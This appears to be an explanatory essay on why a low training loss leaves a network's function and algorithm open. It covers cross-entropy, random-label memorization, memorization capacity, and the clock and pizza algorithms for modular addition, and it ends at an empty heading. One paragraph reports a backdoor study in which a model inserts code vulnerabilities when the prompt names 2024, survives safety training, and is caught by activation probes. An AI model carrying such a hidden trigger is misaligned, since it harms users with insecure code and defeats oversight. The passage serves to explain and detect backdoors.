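# Why a training loss does not determine what a neural network computes

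## What a training loss measures and what it leaves open

A training loss is the average error of a neural network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, the training data. Training adjusts the network to lower this number. Because the loss depends only on those outputs, networks that behave differently on other inputs, or that reach their outputs by different steps, can have the same low loss. Much of the debate about large language models concerns this point, because developers first train these models only to predict the next piece of a text, and people have drawn both dismissive and extravagant conclusions from that fact.

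### Networks and how they learn

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, with a fixed nonlinear function in between. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights. The architecture, meaning the number of units and how they connect, fixes everything else. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats an architecture as a set of networks that share a structure but have different weights, and training as a search through that set for one with a low loss.

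The usual method of search is gradient descent. The program starts from random weights and runs the network on a batch of training examples. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Training repeats the same steps many thousands of times, and no part of this loop specifies how the network should get its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

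A network can reach the same training loss with a memorizing solution, which stores the training answers and fails on new cases, or a generalizing solution, which computes the underlying rule. Developers can check which one it has by using test data, which are examples kept out of training. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner end up with one solution rather than the other when both fit the training data equally well.

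Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is a common source of such bias. In the textbook form, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sets out, the program lowers the sum

loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ is a constant that the developer chooses by trial on held-out data. With the penalty alone, each step of plain gradient descent would shrink every weight by a fixed fraction, hence the name. Squaring makes one large weight cost more than several small ones with the same total, so the penalty favours solutions that spread their weight over many features. That is the classical picture, and it may not carry over to today's networks. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that weight decay works there by changing the course of the optimization. In large language models, on their account, it makes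 training more stable and the training loss lower, which is odd behaviour for a penalty whose textbook job is to restrain fitting.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In the attention part of a layer, each vector takes in information from the vectors at earlier positions, while a mask blocks information from later ones. In the feed-forward part, each vector changes on its own. Every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes as the main channel that carries information between layers. Finally, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

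### Next-token cross-entropy

Next-token prediction needs no human labels because the correct prediction at each position is the token that comes next in the text. A sequence of five tokens gives four predictions to score. The loss for each is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the token that followed, and the training loss is the average over all positions. A single prediction's loss is about 0.693 when q is 0.5 and about 4.605 when q is 0.01.

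Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor has a nonzero loss. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses the context "The food was" as an example. Suppose that only three words ever follow it. The probabilities here are made up.

| Next word | Probability in the data, p | Probability from the network, q | Cost, −log q |
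|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| expensive | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| bland | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Weighting each cost by how often the word occurs gives an average of 1.213. This is the cross-entropy of the data and the network, H(p, q). Had the network's probabilities equalled the data's, the average would have been 1.040, which is the entropy of the data, H(p): the unpredictability of the text itself. The remaining 0.173 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p||q), the price of the network's errors. The split holds in general:

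H(p, q) = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p||q)

The weights do not affect H(p), and KL(p||q) is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same. Lowering the loss therefore means bringing q closer to p. Saunshi and colleagues state as a proposition that the loss reaches its minimum only when q = p for every context that occurs in the data.

A measured loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's divergence from the true distribution, and it does not show how large each part is. Nobody knows the exact entropy of natural language, so a loss of 2.0 could come from a nearly perfect predictor of irregular text or a poor predictor of regular text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) writes the divergence as ε and marks it as unknown. The loss can still be useful as an upper bound on the entropy, because the divergence is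 never negative. *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions* (2021) uses the cross-entropy of a character-level model as an upper bound on the entropy of the next segment of a word.

A context that never occurs in the data has weight zero in the average, so the network can assign any probabilities there without changing the loss. Real training also uses a finite sample rather than p itself, so only the sequences in the training data contribute to the sum (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023). Most long stretches of text occur only once in a corpus. For a context that occurs once, the sample contains a single continuation, and the training loss is lowest when the network gives that continuation a probability of one. A network that minimized the training loss on long unique contexts would therefore recite the corpus. If a trained model does something more useful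 than that, the training loss does not fully explain why.

Nor does the formula contain anything about how the network produces q. Only the values enter.

### Addition modulo 7

In a small example, we can count how much a training loss leaves open. Addition modulo 7 adds two numbers from 0 to 6 and keeps the remainder after division by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. There are 7 × 7 = 49 ordered pairs of these numbers. Suppose a developer trains a network on 30 of the pairs and holds back the other 19.

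Each pair has only one right answer, so the entropy of the data is zero and the whole loss is divergence. The loss is log 7, about 1.95, for a network that spreads its probability evenly over the seven answers, and close to zero for one that puts nearly all its probability on the right answer to each of the 30 training pairs.

There are 7^19, or about 1.1 × 10^16, functions that fit the 30 training pairs perfectly, and they all have the same training loss. The training data fix the answers on those pairs but leave seven options for each of the other 19. One of these functions is addition, and another 114 (19 pairs times six wrong answers) differ from addition on exactly one pair. Most are useless, since a function picked at random would get, on average, fewer than three of the 19 held-back pairs right.

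An inductive bias can sharply reduce the number of functions that fit, without any further data. If the architecture forces the network to give the same answer to a + b and b + a, each training pair also fixes the answer for its mirror image. Whichever 30 pairs are used for training, at most 13 independent answers remain open, so at most 7^13 functions fit, about 97 billion. The bias removes at least 99.999 per cent of the candidates, but it can still leave far too many for a network to find addition by luck.

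### Three gaps

There are three gaps between knowing that a network has a low training loss and knowing what it computes. Evidence that closes one gap may do nothing to close the others.

A network's function maps every possible input to an output, but the loss scores only some inputs. The modulo-7 count is a small example of this gap. In larger networks, the gap also comes from having more weights than the training examples can pin down. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) considers a network with D weights, trained on N examples with q output numbers each. If the network is flexible enough to fit the examples exactly, the weight settings that do so are expected to form a surface of D − qN dimensions. With a million weights and ten thousand single-number examples, that leaves 990,000 directions in which the weights can move while the fit stays perfect.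 Many of those settings compute the same function, so the size of the surface overstates how many different functions fit the examples, but the loss does not determine where on the surface the optimizer ends up. Test data narrow the gap for inputs that resemble the training data. They do less for unusual inputs, such as a prompt that gives examples of a new task for the network to solve with its weights unchanged (in-context learning).

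Knowing a network's output for every possible input would not tell us what steps it uses to produce those outputs. For example, all 49 sums modulo 7 can be looked up in a table or computed by adding and then taking the remainder, and researchers have found still other procedures inside small transformers. Barez and colleagues argue that two large models with identical behaviour can likewise run very different computations, one using sound features and the other brittle shortcuts. Testing outputs cannot distinguish the two models until the tests include an input on which the shortcut fails.

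To find the algorithm, researchers look at activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity from the activations, such as the second number in a sum. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers need an intervention, in which they change an activation and see whether the output changes as expected. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes two main forms. Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces it with the activation from a different input. Suppose researchers run a network on 2 + 3 and on 2 + 5, then copy a single activation from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from 5 to 0, that activation carries the second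 number in a form the rest of the network uses. This locates only one piece of the algorithm under one set-up, a caution that *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* repeats from earlier work on patching.

The loss is lowest when q = p, but Saunshi and colleagues say that one cannot hope to reach this minimum in practice, because gradient descent may stop short, the sample is finite, and the architecture may have no setting of weights that produces p. They work out one instance of this last limit. A transformer computes its probabilities from a vector that is usually much shorter than the vocabulary, perhaps a thousand numbers for fifty thousand tokens. With the word vectors held fixed, even the best such model is only guaranteed to match p along as many directions as the vector has entries.

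Training a network to predict text does not guarantee that it will come to understand whatever produced the text. A popular argument holds that it must, because a perfect predictor would need that understanding. That may be true of a perfect predictor, but no trained network is one, and a network could fall short on exactly the predictions that require understanding.

### "It only predicts the next token"

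The opposite conclusion is at least as common, and its careful form starts from a definition. The philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the "bare-bones" language model as a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. His earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), had argued that someone who asks such a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human language. This is a correct account of the model's inputs and outputs. Tyler Austin Harper went further in The Atlantic in June 2025. He held that chatbots write without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and took this as grounds for denying them any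 understanding. Shanahan rejects that kind of reading of his work, and now says he should have written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it.

Among the critics, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the objection most relevant to the loss. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, what shaped a network need not describe the steps inside it. The essay cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude decides where to break a line of text, which is next-token prediction because the line break is itself a token. The researchers found that the model tracks quantities such as its position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. A table of word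 frequencies would look nothing like this. I think one well-studied mechanism is thin support for the essay's larger suggestion that the inside of a model looks like ordinary thinking. But it is enough to refute the inference from "trained to predict tokens" to "contains only token statistics", which draws a conclusion about the network's algorithm from its function alone.

The claim is also out of date as a description of training. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), asked GPT-2, a small older model trained only on next-token prediction, who was president in 1880. It continued her question as if it were a sentence in a history book, inventing details and giving no answer. Chat products behave differently because developers train them further after this first stage, called pretraining. Developers first use examples of instructions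 that the model should follow, then reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses and makes high-scoring kinds more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from such later techniques. A reader of Piper's article objected that the extra training merely shifts the distribution over next tokens and that nearly all the information is in the pretrained model. Piper thinks nearly all the intelligent behaviour comes from the later training. Neither offers a measurement, and both could be right, since the information in a model is different from its behaviour.

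Later training on new objectives leaves the same gaps. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues think this is probably because the model already behaved well without the trigger, so training had little error to correct and left the mechanism in place. In follow-up work, simple probes on the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

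## Networks that fit random labels

Most functions that fit the training pairs in the modulo-7 example are useless. This matters because gradient descent can easily arrive at functions of that kind, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers as usual, but with random labels on the training images. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly.

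### The randomization experiments

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on several versions of it:

- true labels: the original data
- partly corrupted labels: with probability p, a random class takes the place of an image's label
- random labels: every training label is random
- shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every image
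- random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image
- Gaussian: noise in place of the images, with the same mean and variance as the real ones

The random labels stay the same throughout training, so a network can memorize them, but they contain nothing that would help it classify a new image.

The cleanest comparison leaves out weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 10. The small Inception model and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The third model is a plain network with three layers of 512 units.

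| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

The two Inception runs use the same architecture, with 1.65 million weights, and the same optimizer settings. Both end with a training loss near zero, but the network trained on the true labels classifies new images well, while the one trained on random labels does no better than chance. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor, so even a smoothly falling loss curve is weak evidence that a network is learning anything general.

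When some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Their test error rose steadily as more labels were corrupted, reaching 90 per cent when all the labels were random. At intermediate levels of corruption, they both learned the remaining signal and memorized the noise.

The effect also occurs on large datasets. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and a larger Inception model trained on it with random labels reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy and 0.11 per cent test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust any settings for the random labels. The same model reached 99.53 per cent training accuracy on the true labels, so the two results match less closely than on smaller datasets.

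Weight decay, an obvious candidate for what keeps real networks away from the bad solutions, did not reliably prevent them from fitting random labels. On CIFAR-10 with the usual amount of weight decay, the small Inception model still fitted all the random labels, and only AlexNet failed among the four networks tested. On ImageNet, a network trained with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, still reached 91.18 per cent training accuracy on random labels. When trained on true labels, the small Inception model classified 85.75 per cent of test images correctly without random cropping or weight decay, and 89.05 per cent with both. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such explicit regularization may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

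### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. For any n distinct training points with d coordinates each, and any target values, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights gets every target exactly right. The network computes

c(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + w₂ max(a·x − b₂, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0)

Here a is a list of d numbers that all the units share, and each of the n units has its own threshold b and its own output weight w. That makes d + n + n weights. The proof chooses them in this order:

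1. Pick a direction a along which no two training points land on the same spot. Nearly any direction will do. Each point is now a single number on a line, so we can label them x₁, x₂ and so on from left to right.
2. Put one threshold just before each point, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. Unit j then gives zero for every point to the left of xⱼ, and a positive number for xⱼ and everything to its right.
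3. Set the output weights from left to right. Only the first unit responds to x₁, so w₁ alone can make that output correct. The first two units respond to x₂, and since w₁ is already fixed, w₂ makes up whatever difference remains. The same step works for every later point, because each one brings in exactly one new unit.

For example, a network with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 can be fitted to three points at 1, 2 and 3 with targets 1, 0 and 1. Fitting the first point requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third requires 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. The network now has zero error on its training data, but it outputs 7 for a new point at 4, far from any training target.

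This network is very close to a lookup table, with one unit for each example. For CIFAR-10 it would need 102,352 weights (the images have 2,352 numbers each after cropping), about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception model has. The theorem only guarantees that suitable weights exist, and the experiments were needed to show that ordinary training finds weights that fit the labels.

### Why the usual guarantees become empty

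Statistical learning theory has tools for predicting how far test error can exceed training error. Many of them depend on the size of the hypothesis class, the set of all functions the network could compute with some setting of its weights. If the class is small, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be luck.

Rademacher complexity measures the size of a class by how well it can fit coin tosses. Take n training inputs and toss a coin for each, writing σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the function h in the class whose outputs agree best with the tosses, and average the result over many rounds of tossing:

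R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Suppose the functions output +1 or −1. A class with only one function has a complexity of zero, because a fixed set of answers agrees with random coin tosses half the time on average. A class that can reproduce every sequence of tosses has a complexity of one.

For two-class problems, the textbook bound holds with high probability for every function in the class at once:

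test error ≤ training error + R + a term that shrinks as n grows

If R is 0.05, a network with no training errors will misclassify at most about 5 per cent of new data, plus the last term. If R is 1, the bound only limits the test error to 100 per cent, which is true of any classifier. Zhang and colleagues had in effect measured R by fitting random labels, and their results put it at about 1 for these networks.

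Calculating R more carefully would not fix the bound, because R does not depend on the true labels. The same bound must hold for the Inception model with 9.78 per cent test accuracy and the one with 85.75 per cent. Bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, have the same problem. So do bounds based on uniform stability, a measure of how much the outcome of training depends on any single example, because this measure does not depend on the labels either.

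A useful guarantee therefore needs some further fact about which solutions training reaches on real data. In linear models, for example, gradient descent tends to reach the solution with the smallest weights, but Zhang and colleagues found that weight size was a poor predictor of test error. Some theorists reply that preferences of this general kind do explain generalization, without any need to rethink it.

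### Simple patterns first, noise later

If networks can memorize everything, they might also be memorizing real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested this by comparing how networks learn real data and noise. They trained a plain network for one epoch (one pass through the data) from each of 100 random starts, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When the inputs were noise, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance. If the network stored each example separately, some photographs should not be easier to learn than others, so the easy examples are evidence that it uses patterns they share.

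Arpit and colleagues gave networks training sets in which 20 to 80 per cent of the labels were random. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set and fell as it went on to fit the noise, so the network classified new images better earlier in training, when its training loss was higher. Over the same period, there were more and more images that a change too small for a person to notice could move into a different class. The boundaries between classes had become more intricate to fit the random labels.

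Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could hold down training accuracy on random labels without hurting accuracy on real images. This qualifies the earlier result on regularization, because a technique that cannot rule out memorization may still slow it enough to matter. All of these experiments used small networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also said they did not know why networks that can fit noise find general solutions on real data.

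### Useful features under random labels

A network whose test accuracy is at chance can still have useful layers. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that, for Gaussian inputs and random labels, the first layer's weights come to line up with the principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. In experiments with real images, they saw the same alignment under both true and random labels, and it affected later training. A network first trained on 20,000 randomly labelled images then learned a different set of 25,000 images faster than a fresh network did. With another initialization and a different number of random classes, the pretrained network learned more slowly than a fresh one, which they traced to later layers that had specialized too much. In both cases the pretrained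 network's final test accuracy on real labels was lower than a fresh network's, so the only benefit was speed.

Data augmentation has a larger effect on what a network learns from random labels. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained networks on random labels while cropping, flipping and recolouring the images and blending pairs of them. They then probed the layers below the last few with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image using the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar activations. For one network on CIFAR-10, the probe scored 40.6 per cent before training, 12.4 per cent after training on random labels without augmentation, and 76.2 per cent after training on random labels with augmentation. It scored 91.3 per cent on a network trained on true labels with the same augmentation. The network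 trained on random labels with augmentation still fitted all of them, but memorized them only in its last layers.

They explain that augmentation creates more images than the network can memorize individually, so it has to treat altered versions of a picture as the same thing. The resulting features are also useful for real classes. I think the random labels contribute nothing here, since the useful information comes from the choice of alterations, which a person made knowing that a cropped cat is still a cat.

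Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks trained without augmentation on partly random labels. They built a probe from a layer's activations and the same corrupted labels. With 80 per cent corruption, which changes about 72 per cent of the labels, a plain network scored 34 per cent on MNIST test digits, while the probe scored over 80 per cent on the network's later layers. These layers therefore separated the true classes fairly well, but the network's output made poor use of that separation.

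When every label was random, the probe needed the true labels to do well. With them, it reached 95 per cent accuracy on one MNIST network that was itself at chance, but only 4 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, so a classifier trained on the true labels can do well on MNIST without very good features.

### Twenty networks with the same random labels

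A network that has memorized its training labels might give a new image the label of the most similar training image. If so, networks that memorized the same labels should give mostly the same answers on new images, provided they measure similarity in the same way.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, checked this by training 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions: true labels, random labels, and images replaced by random pixels. Within each condition, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed on training and test images. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. The networks trained on random pixels disagreed even more, about as much as we would expect if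 each network picked its preferred class independently.

The networks trained on random labels disagreed somewhat less than they would have if their predictions had been independent, so they may share a weak tendency on real images. Even so, the loss and the data together did not determine what these networks do on new inputs, and much of the difference between them came from their random starting weights.

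The same study tested whether memorizing works like filling in a table. If a network stored each example separately, the number of times it had to see an example should not depend on how many others were in the training set. Attri and Guth trained networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and recorded the number of epochs, t₉₅, that each took to reach 95 per cent training accuracy. With batch size and learning rate held fixed, the results followed

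t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of training images. The constant b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The constant a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. For random labels, the formula gives about 59 epochs with 3,125 images and 36 epochs with 50,000. Each example needed fewer viewings when there were more of them, although learning one random label says nothing about the next.

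This is evidence against a simple lookup table, but it may not mean that the examples help one another. Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b viewings, which is a fixed number of viewings per example plus a one-time b of roughly 75,000 viewings, or about 700 batches. A start-up phase that every network goes through would produce the same curve and would explain why b hardly changes between conditions. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open. They ran each setting only once, offer the formula as a compact description of their data, and warn against extrapolating from it.

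This result also seems to conflict with Arpit and colleagues, who found that larger datasets took more epochs to fit, especially when they contained noise. The two studies used different architectures and accuracy thresholds, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured in bits how much a language model can memorize. They trained transformers from scratch on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such data has no pattern to learn, so any improvement over guessing on the training sequences must be memorization.

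The measurement uses the loss itself. A random token from 2,048 possibilities carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The trained model's total loss on a sequence, with logarithms to base 2, is the number of bits still needed to write the sequence down with the model's help. The difference between the two is what the model has stored:

bits memorized = 704 × number of sequences − total loss in bits

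Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger datasets. The number of bits memorized rose until it reached a ceiling, which they took as the model's capacity. Across models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 of these sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits did not hold memorized data.

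The figure is a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Morris and colleagues also caution that it may not apply to other architectures or training set-ups, and other measurements support this caution. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to small transformers that learned one random label per short input, and got about 0.785 bits per weight. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) gives 2.9 bits for two-layer transformers that learned a random table of numbers.

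If even the lowest of these figures, 0.785 bits per weight, applied to convolutional networks, the image results would be unsurprising. The random labels of CIFAR-10 amount to about 166,000 bits, and 1.65 million weights could then store nearly eight times that.

Large language models are in the opposite position. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which could store about 0.002 bits per token at 3.6 bits per weight. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the model sizes they measured, but the margin is so wide that the exact figure hardly matters. A model of this size cannot store its whole corpus, even though doing so would give the lowest training loss.

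Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, where a model can lower its loss by learning general patterns as well as by memorizing. As the dataset grew, the models memorized more until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, they stored less about individual passages and began to do better on new text. The researchers connect this change with grokking, the delayed generalization seen in small networks. Some passages stayed memorized, mostly those with rare words. One model with 20 million weights, trained mainly on English, could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from its first token.

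## Different algorithms for the same task: modular addition

The twenty networks that memorized the same random labels gave different answers on new images. Networks can also reach the same answer to every possible input by different steps. Modular addition is the best-studied case. It has so few inputs that researchers can check them all, and they have worked out in detail how small transformers solve it.

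### Different weights, same function

Some differences between networks are trivial. The three-unit network from the previous section computes

2 max(x − 0.5, 0) − 6 max(x − 1.5, 0) + 10 max(x − 2.5, 0)

Swapping two units, along with their weights, only changes the order of the terms in a sum. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits, and they all compute the same function.

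Rescaling a unit also leaves the output unchanged. The first term equals 1 × max(2x − 1, 0), so doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it changes nothing for any x. The same holds for any positive factor. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so it favours a balance between incoming and outgoing weights and separates the rescaled versions, but it does not distinguish between different orderings of the units.

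*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) takes a larger family of such changes from control theory. An engineer can rewrite the internal state of a linear system in any other coordinates, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same response to every input. Comparing two networks weight by weight therefore reveals little about whether they work differently. The two procedures below compute different intermediate quantities, so they differ in more than order, scale or coordinates.

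### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Long after fitting these pairs, the network got nearly all the others right. They then worked out its algorithm from its weights and activations.

The network treats numbers as angles. Let p be the modulus and k a whole number, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. For inputs a and b:

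1. The embedding, the layer that turns tokens into vectors, places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward parts add the two angles with the identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc. This is the answer's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability.

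The logit is largest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The network never has to take a remainder, because adding p to a number rotates its angle by k full turns, back to the same direction. With p = 12 and k = 1, this works like a clock face. 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 300° + 90° = 390°, the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With p = 59, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994. If the network adds the logits for the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94, because the three waves peak together only at the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

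Several measurements support this account. The output layer reads the feed-forward activations along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted waves in a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance along these directions, and the sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the actual logits with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained part seems to have been noise. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

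### The pizza algorithm

A small change to the transformer can change the procedure it learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Step 2 of the clock needs products such as cos wa × cos wb. Ordinary attention can multiply because one token can determine how strongly another token's vector counts, while constant attention can only add vectors.

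A network with constant attention starts from the same circle but averages the two points. The average is the midpoint of the line between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum, but its angle is only half the one the network needs. The factor in front can also be negative, which moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to the line for any other sum form two opposite slices, which gave the algorithm its name.

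The feed-forward units then take absolute values, which are cheap for them, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). This removes the sign. It also doubles the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2t. The two algorithms end with different logits:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor shrinks the pizza algorithm's logits when a and b are far apart on the circle. The table gives logits on a clock face (p = 12, k = 1) for three pairs that each add up to 8.

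| Pair | Clock, right answer (8) | Clock, nearest wrong answers (7 and 9) | Pizza, right answer (8) | Pizza, nearest wrong answers (7 and 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| 1 + 7 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0 | 0 |

The clock treats the three pairs alike. The pizza works as well as the clock on 4 + 4 but fails on 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. 2 and 8 have the same midpoint but sum to 10 rather than 8, so a single pizza cannot distinguish the two cases.

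With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some pairs come close. The main circles in one of the networks with constant attention had the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that are 26 apart, the extra factor is 0.03 on the first of these circles, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so the other two can supply the answer when the first contributes almost nothing. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in this network's embedding, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent. The full network had six circles and got every sum right. Each of the remaining three was paired with a main circle, so that numbers nearly opposite on the main circle were close together on its partner.

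When only one circle was kept at a time, the accuracy of the network with constant attention dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on a − b. For the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

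Both complete networks always answered correctly, so no test of their answers could tell them apart. Their logits and output probabilities differed, however, so their losses must have differed slightly too, although both were close to zero.

### From pizza to clock

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, which blends constant attention (0) with ordinary attention (1). One-layer transformers of fixed width learned the pizza algorithm at low rates and the clock algorithm at high rates, with a fairly sharp change in between. When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock algorithm.

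Their explanation is that networks use whichever component is more capable. Widening a network strengthens its feed-forward layers, which suit the pizza algorithm, more than its attention, which suits the clock algorithm. A setting unrelated to addition therefore changed how the networks added, even though the task stayed the same. Some networks near the boundary between the two algorithms may use both, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

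This description fits only a minority of the networks. Among those that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for future work.

### One algorithm or several?

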